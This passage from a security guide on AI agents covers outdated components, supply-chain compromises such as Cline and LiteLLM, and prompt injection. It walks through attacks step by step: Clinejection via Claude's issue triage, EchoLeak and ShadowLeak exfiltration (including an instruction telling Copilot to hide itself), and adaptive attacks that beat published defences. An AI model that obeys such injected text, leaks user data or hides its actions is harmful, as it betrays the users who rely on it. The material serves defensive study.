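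The FreeBSD case has drawn criticism. According to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, the code came from the University of Michigan, and MIT fixed its copy in 2007, a year before FreeBSD imported an unfixed one. The blog argues that Mythos had seen MIT's fix in training and merely retrieved it. That is possible, but the fix's existence doesn't prove that the model relied on it. Carlini and colleagues also reported that Mythos wrote a working attack without human help, which an earlier model could not do.

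If the blog's history is right, a fix existed for more than 17 years but never reached FreeBSD's copy of the code. This is a serious warning for anyone who keeps an inventory, because an SBOM entry for FreeBSD would not show that part of its code came from somewhere else. A search for flaws in the original would therefore miss the copy.

Outsiders could check very little of Anthropic's wider claim in April that it had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities. Developers had fixed fewer than 1% of what the company had found, and it withheld the details of the rest. Contractors it paid reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

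The clearest short-term danger is to outdated versions. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025. It selected 40 that looked usable in an attack and wrote a working attack for more than half of them. They called a patch "a roadmap to the bug". Each time an AI model helps repair an old flaw, the patch improves the maintained version but also gives attackers another way into products that have not yet been updated.

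### The browser inside Cursor and Windsurf

Cursor and Windsurf are code editors with built-in AI agents, and in 2025 both contained an outdated browser engine. Both are modified versions of VS Code, Microsoft's open-source editor. VS Code runs on Electron, a framework for desktop programs, and Electron contains Chromium and its JavaScript engine, V8. A fix to Chromium therefore has to pass through Electron and VS Code before Cursor or Windsurf can ship it.

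The security company OX Security found that both editors used VS Code 1.99.3 when version 1.103.2 was current. The gap in Chromium was more serious. Their version was six major releases behind, although Microsoft had kept the Chromium in VS Code up to date. OX Security first counted at least 80 known flaws in the outdated engine. Its *Forked and Forgotten* puts the count at 94 by October 2025.

OX then tested one of the 94, CVE-2025-7656 (a CVE number identifies a published vulnerability). The flaw is in the part of V8 that turns frequently used JavaScript into faster machine code. A web page can create a function with about 40,000 arguments and call it repeatedly until V8 tries to optimise it. V8 then miscalculates how much space the arguments need, because the result is too large for the field that stores it.

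In OX's demonstration, the victim clicked a link that opened Cursor with a prompt already written. The prompt made Cursor visit OX's web page in its built-in browser, and the page triggered the flaw. Since the harmful code was on the page, a scan of the prompt would not have found it. When OX ran the same code on VS Code, it worked on an old version but failed on the current one, which is good evidence that the outdated engine was the cause.

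The demonstration only crashed the part of the editor that displayed the page. OX inferred that an attacker could use the same memory error to run code and then steal passwords or source code. The inference is reasonable, since attackers have used other V8 flaws that way, but OX did not show it in either editor. OX also wrote that it had "successfully weaponized" the flaw, which suggests more than the crash it demonstrated.

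OX called all 94 flaws exploitable, but conceded in its earlier article that a browser flaw might not apply to a desktop application. However, OX also named four flaws there in the outdated engine that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as used in real attacks.

OX reported its findings to both companies on 12 October 2025. Windsurf had not replied by the time OX published. Cursor replied, "We consider self-DOS to be out of scope," meaning that users could only cause a denial of service on themselves by crashing their own editor. "Self-DOS" is a poor description of an attack that starts with someone else's link, even though OX had shown only a crash.

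The count of 94 flaws applies to the editors as they were in October 2025. Cursor has since released many versions, and in August 2026 it asked users to install 3.13.25 or later for a different reason. Cursor's version number doesn't show which version of Chromium it contains, but its About window lists the versions of VS Code, Electron and Chromium. A user can compare the Chromium version with the current release of Chrome.

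### Cursor and the planted git.exe

The August update fixed a flaw that did not require an outdated library. When a Windows program asks for another program by its short name, such as "git", Windows may look in the current folder before it looks in the usual places for installed software. This rule, which goes back to DOS, is mostly harmless when the folder holds the user's own programs, but much riskier when the folder came from a stranger.

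According to *Cursor 0day*, published by the AI security firm Mindgard on 14 July 2026, an attacker could put a malicious program called git.exe in the main folder of a project. When a developer opened the project in Cursor on Windows, Cursor tried to run Git to find the top of the repository and ran the attacker's program instead. Cursor didn't ask for approval, and it ran the program repeatedly while the project stayed open. Mindgard demonstrated this with a renamed copy of the Windows Calculator, which kept opening new windows.

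An attacker's program would have had the developer's permissions. No AI model was involved, as The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, so a defence against prompt injection would not have helped.

Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told The Hacker News that Cursor probably passed Windows the short name, but that his firm had not verified this. He also said that VS Code does not behave this way and that Cursor's developers introduced the problem. The old Windows rule had already led to almost the same flaw in 2020, in Git Credential Manager Core, a tool that stores passwords for Git. Researchers demonstrated that flaw with a renamed Calculator too.

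Mindgard had reported the flaw on 15 December 2025. The firm that runs Cursor's bug-reporting programme reproduced it in January, but Mindgard asked for updates between February and April and heard nothing about a fix. Mindgard last confirmed the flaw on 30 April, in version 3.2.16. The official record, VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), rates its severity at 8.7 or 8.8 out of 10, depending on the version of the scale.

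Cursor at first defended the behaviour, arguing in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* that customers decide which repositories to open and share responsibility for the contents. It recommended Workspace Trust, a setting that opens untrusted folders in a restricted mode. Mindgard replied in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* that software should never silently run code because someone opened a folder. Mindgard has the better argument, because developers open strangers' projects to find out what is in them and can't judge the contents beforehand.

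*Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a patch on 28 July, and Cursor confirmed the repair in August. The editor now finds Git by its full path and rejects any copy inside the open folder. In Cursor's *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a staff member confirmed that the company had changed how the editor searches for Git and was not relying on Workspace Trust alone.

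The Hacker News reported that another security firm, Cymulate, had found the same weakness in GitHub's Copilot CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex desktop app, and that none of them had a fix as of 4 June. Copilot CLI ran the planted program before it asked whether the user trusted the folder, so the prompt offered no protection. In August, *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) described a separate Cursor flaw that also let commands run before the user had granted trust. Cursor fixed it in three days.

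An SBOM would not have revealed the planted git.exe, because every component it listed could have been up to date. Anyone examining an agent also has to check which programs it starts automatically and how it finds them.

### How common are known flaws in AI software?

Three studies from 2025 give a rough idea. The first is the work on Hugging Face applications. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the public code behind language models, and *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected MCP servers from six online directories.

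| Study | Sample | Main result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 3,859 applications on Hugging Face | 49% depend on a library with a known flaw | Many are little-used demonstrations |
| Liu and colleagues | 52 repositories for language models | 75.8% of those with a dependency file include a vulnerable version | Small sample of model code, not of agents |
| Guo and colleagues | 8,060 MCP servers | 21.9% had no update for more than a year | Inactivity does not prove a flaw |

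The figure of 49% is the most relevant to agents. To produce it, Ma and colleagues read the libraries each developer had declared, followed their dependencies and matched the versions to databases of flaws. They did not attack the applications, so the figure doesn't mean that attackers could break into half of all AI products. Nearly two-thirds of the applications had 50 "likes" or fewer, and flaws in a weekend demonstration that nobody maintains are weak evidence about a commercial assistant with a security team. The method could also miss components that a developer had bundled without declaring, as in Cursor's case.

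The same study suggests that much of the exposure is avoidable. About 70% of the affected applications used at least one vulnerable library that already had a fixed version. Pillow, a library that opens images, had the most critical flaws, with 36 across its versions. An agent that reads email attachments may well use it.

It is unclear what the 75.8% from Liu and colleagues is a percentage of, because only 30 of the 52 repositories had a dependency file and 75.8% of 30 is not a whole number. Their more useful finding is that half of the flaws in these libraries stayed undisclosed for more than 56 months, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. A clean scan therefore means only that nobody has published a flaw in those versions yet.

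A small MCP server that does a single job may need no changes for a year, even as its libraries become outdated. Guo and colleagues counted servers in directories rather than installations, so the share of users who depend on an inactive server could be much lower than 21.9%, or higher.

### Does an attacker ever reach the flawed code?

Developers often object that scanners exaggerate. A scanner matches names and versions but usually can't detect whether a program uses the flawed part of a library. If an application uses an image library only to resize its own logo, a flaw in how the library reads a rare file format will probably never matter. For this reason, some makers publish statements that a listed flaw does not affect their product. The objection is sound for much ordinary software, so the share of applications an attacker could exploit is lower than 49%.

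To exploit a flaw, an attacker needs a path through the program to the flawed code and a way to send data along that path, and agents make both easier to get.

A person might delete a stranger's email unread, but the assistant opens the attachment to check whether it is the restaurant's confirmation. Its PDF and image libraries therefore process files from anyone who knows the user's email address. OX's demonstration also used the editor's ability to act on a prompt and open a page.

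Another Cursor flaw, CVE-2026-26268, depended on the agent running Git commands on its own. According to VPNCentral's *Cursor AI coding agent flaw lets malicious repositories run code*, an attacker could hide a second repository inside a project and give it a hook, which is a script that Git runs automatically at certain moments. Even if the developer only asked the agent to explain the code, the agent could run a Git command inside the hidden repository and start the script. Cursor fixed this in version 2.5.

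An agent with command-line access can start any program on the computer. Its developer can't list in advance which code it will use, because the model decides while it works. An attacker could even choose which flaw to reach by sending an email that asks the agent to convert an attached file with a particular old tool. Before dismissing a flaw as unreachable, the developer of such an agent should have to show that none of its tools can start the affected code.

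These cases show that the routes exist, but not how often attackers use them. They suggest first checking the components that process material from strangers, such as the browser engine, Git and the libraries that open images, PDFs, videos and compressed files. A flaw in a library that formats dates for an internal log is less urgent.

### The risk from many components

Even if each component is very unlikely to fail, a program with hundreds of them may not be safe. Suppose an attacker has a probability p of taking over the agent through any one component in a year, and the agent has n components. If the components fail independently, the chance that all of them hold is (1−p)^n, so the chance that at least one gives the attacker access is

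1 − (1−p)^n.

With an invented p of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, the chance is about 4.9% a year for 100 components and 18.1% for 400. If p doubles to 0.1%, perhaps because AI models make attacks on known flaws cheaper, the chance for 400 components rises to about 33%. Nobody has measured p for consumer agents, so these numbers only illustrate how risk accumulates.

As with the six apps in the earlier example, it is unrealistic to treat the libraries as independent, because several may contain the same copied decoder or depend on the same package. Guo and colleagues found that MCP servers written in Java overwhelmingly use the Spring framework, so a single flaw in Spring could affect many servers at once.

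Shared flaws of this kind make the formula overestimate the risk to a single user. If the 400 components came in groups of four that always failed together, they would behave like 100 separate components, and the chance would drop from 18.1% to 4.9%. However the failures are related, the chance can't exceed n × p, which is 20% here. Across all users, shared flaws are worse, because an attacker who finds one can use it against many products.

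Assuming that every component has the same p is more misleading. If five of the 400 handle files and pages from strangers and have a yearly risk of 1% each, while the other 395 have a risk of 0.01% each, the total is about 8.6%. Removing 100 of the low-risk libraries lowers it only to 7.7%, whereas isolating the five exposed ones so that they can't use the agent's access lowers it to 3.9%.

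## Updating old parts without installing a malicious release

Updating would remove nearly all the known flaws that Ma and colleagues found, but a new version may contain malicious code that nobody has noticed yet.

Malicious releases are rarer than ordinary flaws but usually worse. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) points out that many flaws are hard to exploit, whereas malicious code can do harm immediately.

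### Pinning and lock files

Developers tell the installer which versions of a library to accept. In npm, the main package registry and installer for JavaScript, the entry "^1.2.0" accepts any version from 1.2.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. This is called a floating dependency, and the next installation automatically picks up a new release in that range, whether it contains a fix or malicious code. Pinning means accepting exactly one version until someone changes the entry by hand.

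Pinning fixes the versions of a project's direct dependencies only, so indirect ones can still update to a malicious release. He et al. replayed 12 months of updates for a large sample of npm projects. As expected, pinning left the projects with more outdated and vulnerable libraries. It also increased exposure to malicious updates in projects with 498 or more dependencies, which made up 26% of the GitHub repositories in the sample. The researchers attribute the increase to npm's version resolution, which tries to share one copy of a library among all the packages that need it but installs several copies when their requirements conflict. Pins probably create more of these conflicts, and each extra copy can bring in unpinned dependencies of its own.

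A lock file also fixes the versions of transitive dependencies. However, according to He and colleagues, a library cannot pass its lock file on to the programs that use it, and floating entries can pull in new releases whenever a developer regenerates the file. The developer of an agent should therefore install only from the lock file and review every change to it.

Pinning a release doesn't always keep its code the same, because many projects identify the release by its tag, a label that the owner can move to different code. In March 2026, attackers who had broken into Trivy, a security scanner, poisoned 75 of the 76 tags on its GitHub add-on, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. A safer pin uses a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if the code changes.

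Agents can also install libraries while they work. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts for a particular task. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how the security firm SafeDep showed that a skill could turn malicious after a review. The skill's script was harmless, but it named a library without specifying a version. If an attacker later published a malicious version of that library, the next run would install it, even though the skill's own files had not changed. A reviewer could not have caught the malicious code because it did not exist yet. Pinning the library to a specific version would have prevented this.

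### The attack on Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent that runs in a code editor or on the command line. In February 2026 someone published an altered version of the command-line program. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is Cline's own account of the incident, and *Clinejection* is the account by Adnan Khan, the researcher who had found the underlying weakness.

The attack began with another agent, Anthropic's Claude. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up an automated job that used Claude to sort the issues people posted about the project. Claude could run commands, and the job copied each issue's title into Claude's prompt. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore post an issue with an instruction in the title to install a malicious package.

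That job could not change Cline's code, but it shared a cache with the job that published nightly test releases. The cache stored files to speed up later jobs. An attacker could add more than 10 gigabytes of junk to it, causing GitHub to delete the genuine files, and then put altered ones in their place. The nightly job would load the altered files and run the attacker's code, which could copy the tokens used to publish Cline. Khan noted that the tokens for nightly releases could also publish ordinary releases.

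Khan reported all this on 1 January and followed up by email and direct message, but received only an automatic ticket number. Someone else may have been trying the same route by then. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes the security firm Grith, which found that an attacker had posted an issue with a hidden instruction on 28 January. Khan saw suspicious failures in the nightly job over the following days, but he could not tell how the intruder had got in.

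Khan published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. But Rizwan writes that the team deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The page they used to check for active tokens showed none. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

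At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0. Apart from the version number, the only change from the previous release was one line that made npm install OpenClaw, a different agent, after it installed Cline. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., about eight hours later. The editor extensions, which Khan says had passed 5 million installs, were not affected.

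Nobody has published a count of affected computers. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, but one computer can download a package several times, and automated build systems often do. Krebs on Security wrote that the attack affected "thousands of systems", which is consistent with the download count but not proven by it.

Rizwan called OpenClaw a legitimate project that posed no security risk. Likhith, of the security firm StepSecurity, considered it dangerous to install secretly because it runs in the background with broad access to files and commands. He also cited a serious flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but the added line requested the latest version, which should have included the fix by then. Plate (2026) judged the overall impact low in *Supply chain attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*. That seems right for the damage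 done, but the attacker could have used the same line to install a program that steals passwords.

### What attackers did with stolen access at Nx and LiteLLM

On 26 August 2025, attackers used a stolen npm token to publish malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, and these stayed available for four hours, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*. The malware searched each computer for tokens, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* adds that it also looked for the configurations of AI tools, which can contain keys to a user's other services. The malware uploaded what it found to public repositories on GitHub. Semgrep's *Security Alert* (2025) reported at least 1,400 victims.

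The attack continued after the malicious package was deleted, because the stolen tokens still worked. According to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, attackers used them on 28 August to enter victims' GitHub accounts and make private repositories public. Safety also reports that Nx's editor extension had installed the malicious versions automatically, so some victims may never have chosen to update. Anyone whose agent has run a malicious release should revoke every token and key it could reach, using the access table described earlier as a checklist.

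LiteLLM lets a program use models from many companies through one interface, so it often handles the keys for all of them. Its developers used the Trivy scanner in their build process. After the break-in at Trivy, attackers obtained LiteLLM's publishing token and released two malicious versions on 24 March 2026. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, say these versions were available for about 40 minutes. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* says they were available for about three hours, and that LiteLLM is usually downloaded 3.4 million times a day.

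Pinning did help here. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* cites the company's statement that its official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, was not affected because it used pinned dependencies.

### What signed provenance can prove

Signed provenance is a cryptographic record that links a package to its source code and to the automated job that built it. StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the altered Cline release after 14 minutes because the release had no such record and was published from an ordinary user account.

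Likhith says all of Cline's earlier legitimate releases had provenance, whereas Rizwan says versions from 2.4.0 onwards "now include" it. Either way, npm accepted a release without provenance because the old token was still valid. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Provenance protects users only if the registry or their installer rejects packages that lack it.

A valid signature does not show that code is safe. On 21 October 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM again, and its own release system "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026). The malware stole credentials and loaded tools for running further code remotely. The company had rebuilt this system after the March attack, with isolated environments and stronger checks, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The signature correctly identified the release system as the package's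 source, but attackers had taken control of that system.

### How long to wait

With a waiting period, or cooldown, an installer ignores any release younger than a set number of days, which gives others time to discover malware. Several installers, including npm, pnpm and uv, now offer one. GitHub added the option to Dependabot, its tool for automatic updates, in July 2025.

Few projects used Dependabot's cooldown at first. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot and found that 135 had adopted a cooldown by 30 April 2026. The most common general delay was seven days, at 64.3% of those set. In *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), a report on a government meeting about software supply chains, a participant described delays from a day to several weeks.

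The malicious releases of Cline and Nx, and those of LiteLLM in March, were available for eight hours or less, so any installation that enforced a one-day wait would have avoided them. But a wait only helps if someone finds the malware before it ends. An automated monitor caught the Cline release, whereas the LiteLLM malware was discovered because it crashed a computer at the firm FutureSearch, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. If everyone waited, accidental discoveries like this would come later. A short wait also does little against a backdoor hidden well enough to go unnoticed for weeks.

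A simple model shows how the two risks trade off. Let D be the number of days a developer waits before installing a release, and let

risk = aD + b·e^(−D/τ).

Here a is the chance, for each day of delay, that an attacker exploits a flaw the update would have fixed. The chance that the release is malicious is b, and τ is the average time until someone detects a malicious release. The first term grows as the developer waits and the second shrinks. The total is lowest when the two change at the same rate, which gives

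D = τ·ln(b/(aτ)).

If the result is negative, the best wait is zero. With invented values of 0.01% a day for a, 0.1% for b and two days for τ, the best wait is about 3.2 days. If attackers start exploiting known flaws three times as fast, raising a to 0.03% a day, the best wait falls to about one day.

| Wait | Total risk if a = 0.01% a day | Total risk if a = 0.03% a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100% | 0.100% |
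| 1 day | 0.071% | 0.091% |
| 3.2 days | 0.052% | 0.116% |
| 7 days | 0.073% | 0.213% |

The popular seven-day delay is better than no delay against the slower attackers, but it more than doubles the risk against the faster ones. The attacks above suggest that τ may be less than two days. If τ is six hours and a is 0.01%, the best wait is about 22 hours.

An urgent security fix should skip the wait because *a* is much higher. With the same *b* and a *τ* of two days, waiting stops making sense once *a* reaches 0.05% a day, and *a* could easily exceed that for a flaw attackers are already using. The developer should still confirm that the maintainers announced the fix and check its provenance, since an attacker could describe a malicious release as an urgent repair.

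The time between a fix and its first exploitation largely determines *a*. Attackers can often start early, because a fix may be available before the official notice. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that developers had fixed 83.4% of npm vulnerabilities before the publication date, while 6.9% still had no fix. AI models that can turn a published patch into a working attack, as Mythos did, are likely to shorten the time to exploitation further. This time also varies between components, so using the same update delay for all of them is a poor policy. Components that process material from strangers need the shortest delay.

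### Backports and abandoned libraries

A developer can get a fix with less new code if the maintainers backport it, adding only the repair to an older version. For example, LiteLLM's developers fixed an ordinary memory bug on 3 September 2026 in the code for the next version, but released version 1.100.0 two days later without the fix. After a customer's servers repeatedly ran out of memory, they backported the repair and published it as 1.100.1 on 9 September, according to LiteLLM. Users of 1.100.0 could then install the repair without moving to the next version.

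An abandoned library gets no backports, so the developer has to replace it, take it over or remove it. Taking it over is a lot of work, because the developer then has to watch for flaws in code that someone else wrote. Removal is often practical when the program uses only a small part of the library.

Using fewer libraries also reduces exposure to malicious updates. On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two Python packages, one of which was Mistral AI's official library for using its models. LiteLLM supports Mistral's models but was unaffected because it sends requests to Mistral directly and does not install that library. However, when developers replace a library with their own code, outside researchers are less likely to examine that code.

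### When a language model chooses the version

Coding agents now write the list of libraries a program uses as well as the program itself, and they often choose old versions. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 programming tasks from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The models had to write Python code and either note a version beside each library or produce a separate file listing the libraries. The researchers then checked the versions against a database of known flaws.

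When the models noted versions beside the libraries, 36.7% to 55.7% of tasks, depending on the model, included at least one version with a known flaw. Of the vulnerable versions, 63% to 75% had a flaw rated high or critical. Most of the flaws were public before the models' training data ended, so the models could in principle have avoided them.

The models also tended to choose the same versions. For the popular library `requests`, 75% of the version notes specified 2.31.0, although more than 50 versions exist. The typical version they chose was released 9 to 31 months before the model's training data ended, probably because older releases appear in more of the text that models learn from. A flaw in one of these commonly chosen versions could end up in many unrelated programs.

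The headline range probably overstates the risk for ordinary code, because Wang and colleagues included only libraries with at least one recorded flaw. They also assumed the latest release as of February 2026 when a model gave no version. The most common vulnerable entry, version 6.0.1 of the web framework Django, probably comes from this rule, because most of the models' training data ended before its release. But it also shows that the latest release can have known flaws, so telling an agent to always install the newest version does not solve the problem.

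A small update often doesn't remove every known flaw either. Of the 1,289 vulnerable library versions in the study, only 63 had an alternative without known flaws in the same major series. For the rest, the developer would have to move to a new major version, which may require changing the program, or accept a version with at least one known flaw.

About 11% of the library versions that models listed were never published. Most of these errors only make installation fail. An invented library name is more dangerous, because an attacker can register a malicious library under that name and wait for an agent to install it.

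Giving the models version limits from an outside source substantially reduced the number of vulnerable versions they chose, while telling them to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference. A developer can therefore let the agent propose a library and have a separate program select the version, check it against a vulnerability database and enforce the waiting period before anything is installed.

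## Checking whether outside text can steer the agent

Prompt injection can work even if the agent's components have no flaws, and nobody knows how to rule it out. Anyone checking an agent therefore has to find out which strangers can get text to the model, and how often the agent is likely to carry out their instructions.

### Why the model can't reliably separate instructions from data

A language model receives one long sequence of text. For the dinner assistant, this includes the developer's rules, the user's request and tool results, such as an email from the restaurant. The model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from everything that came before. A developer can put labels around the email to mark it as data, and the model's maker can train the model to ignore commands between such labels. But the labels are text too, and training only makes the model less likely to obey the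 email.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which compares the two attacks. In SQL injection, the older one, an attacker types database commands into a website form. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never runs the contents as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, and David C concluded that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely.

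He called the model an "inherently confusable deputy". *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) also groups prompt injection with confused-deputy attacks. The capabilities Hardy proposed would have fixed Tymshare's compiler, but an agent's model chooses which access to use after reading the attacker's text. Every permission check then passes, and there may be no faulty code to fix.

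### Listing the channels for strangers' text

The access table for the dinner assistant is a good starting point. For each data store the assistant can read, a reviewer can ask who is able to add text to it without the user's approval.

| Channel | Who can write to it | When the assistant reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who knows her address | When it looks for the restaurant's confirmation |
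| Calendar invitations | Anyone who can invite her to an event | When it looks for a free evening |
| Messages and notifications | Anyone who can contact her | When it looks for her friends' replies |
| Shared files | Anyone who can edit a file or share one with her | When a search returns the file |
| Web pages | The site's owner, reviewers and advertisers | When it compares restaurants |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever maintains the MCP server | Often at the start of a task, even if it never uses the tool |
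| Stored memory | Anyone whose text an earlier task saved | In later tasks, perhaps months afterwards |

People tend to overlook tool descriptions and memory. The model is supposed to act on a tool description, because it explains what the tool does and how to call it. Memory can preserve an attack. If the assistant saves an instruction from an email in March, it may follow that instruction in June, even if the user has since deleted the email.

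Malicious calendar invitations can also steer an agent. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) cites a 2024 demonstration in which such invitations led Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office workers, to forward sensitive emails to outsiders.

The user can test each channel with a harmless instruction. For example, she might use a second account to email herself a request that any AI reading the message include the word "marmalade" in its summary. If the assistant follows the request rather than just reporting it, strangers can steer it by email. If it doesn't, different wording might still work.

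### EchoLeak: from one email to lost data

In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security found an attack, which it named EchoLeak, in which a single email from outside a company could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak the company's data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked.

1. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email. It contains instructions meant for Copilot but worded as a request to the employee.
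2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about her work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and includes an image in its answer. The image's web address contains confidential details.
4. The employee's app loads the image automatically, which sends those details to the attacker's server.

The employee wouldn't have to click anything. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so she would see at most a broken image.

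Microsoft had three safeguards against this, and the attack got past all of them. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the email read like normal business correspondence. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. The browser blocked images from unapproved sites, but an approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch the attacker's address for the browser. The gaps in the link filter and the approved list were ordinary software faults that Microsoft could fix. But Copilot could read the files without any such fault, because it had permission and the employee had asked it to search.

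Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the problem's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack on Copilot that came before EchoLeak, which targeted the same product. In the earlier attack, reported in February 2024, a phishing email led Copilot to collect data from the user's inbox and hide it in a link. The user had to click that link, whereas EchoLeak needed no click. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production AI system. Besides the earlier attack, "weaponized" is a strong word for something only researchers are known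 to have done.

A related attack, ShadowLeak, worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The agent made the visit from OpenAI's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the user's browser and her employer's monitoring software might therefore show no trace of it. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in August 2025, and there was no evidence of victims.

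The EchoLeak attacker needed the image because Copilot could not send email on its own. The dinner assistant can send email, so an attacker whose injection succeeds could tell it to forward the data.

### How defences perform when the attacker adapts

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argued that this is a poor measure of how well the defence will work against a real attacker, who can study it and try again. They tested 12 published defences, most of them against prompt injection. Some add warnings to the prompt, some train the model on examples of attacks, and some use a separate model to filter text. Others run a hidden test to check whether outside text has changed the model's behaviour.

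In the researchers' automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed texts, observed how the defended system responded, and revised the most promising attempts. The program had up to 800 tries per scenario in tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. The researchers also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had originally reported success rates near zero. The results below are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

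| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting, which marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| PromptGuard, a filter | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| MELON, a hidden test | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best in this table, but it also blocked so much legitimate text that the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. A perfect score on the fixed attack was little evidence of security. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence, resisted that attack every time, but the adaptive search succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios. People and the search program both attempted 29 of the scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of these, while at least one person succeeded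 in each.

These conditions favoured the attackers. The search program had access to a filter's confidence score, which an outsider normally doesn't, and the models date from 2025. The researchers also left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because their attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. They still considered filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

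Filters also struggle with harmful actions that look legitimate. Zhang and Jiang's safety system caught every harmful request in a benchmark of crimes such as writing malware, but only 4 of 27 injected tasks in AgentDojo. A payment to an attacker looks like any other payment unless the filter has information about whom the user meant to pay. The system's narrow rules explain much of the failure, since an ordinary language model used as a filter caught more of the same tasks, though still only about 59%.

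### Results from 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a larger competition, run by the security firm Gray Swan with AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

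In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no sign of it. In one, a user asked for a summary of her urgent emails, and the attacker's text had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take, so real attackers would usually have a harder time. But the percentages average skilled participants with beginners, so they don't show how often a determined expert would succeed.

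Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 report on the model's safety tests, gives more detailed results. The table shows those with extended reasoning switched on. Each pair gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no added safeguards | Opus 5, no added safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
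|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen | 200 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

The safeguards in the coding and screen tests were probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browser test added a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. That would be a strong defence if the layers' failures were unrelated, but Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of filters by searching for text that passed all of them at once.

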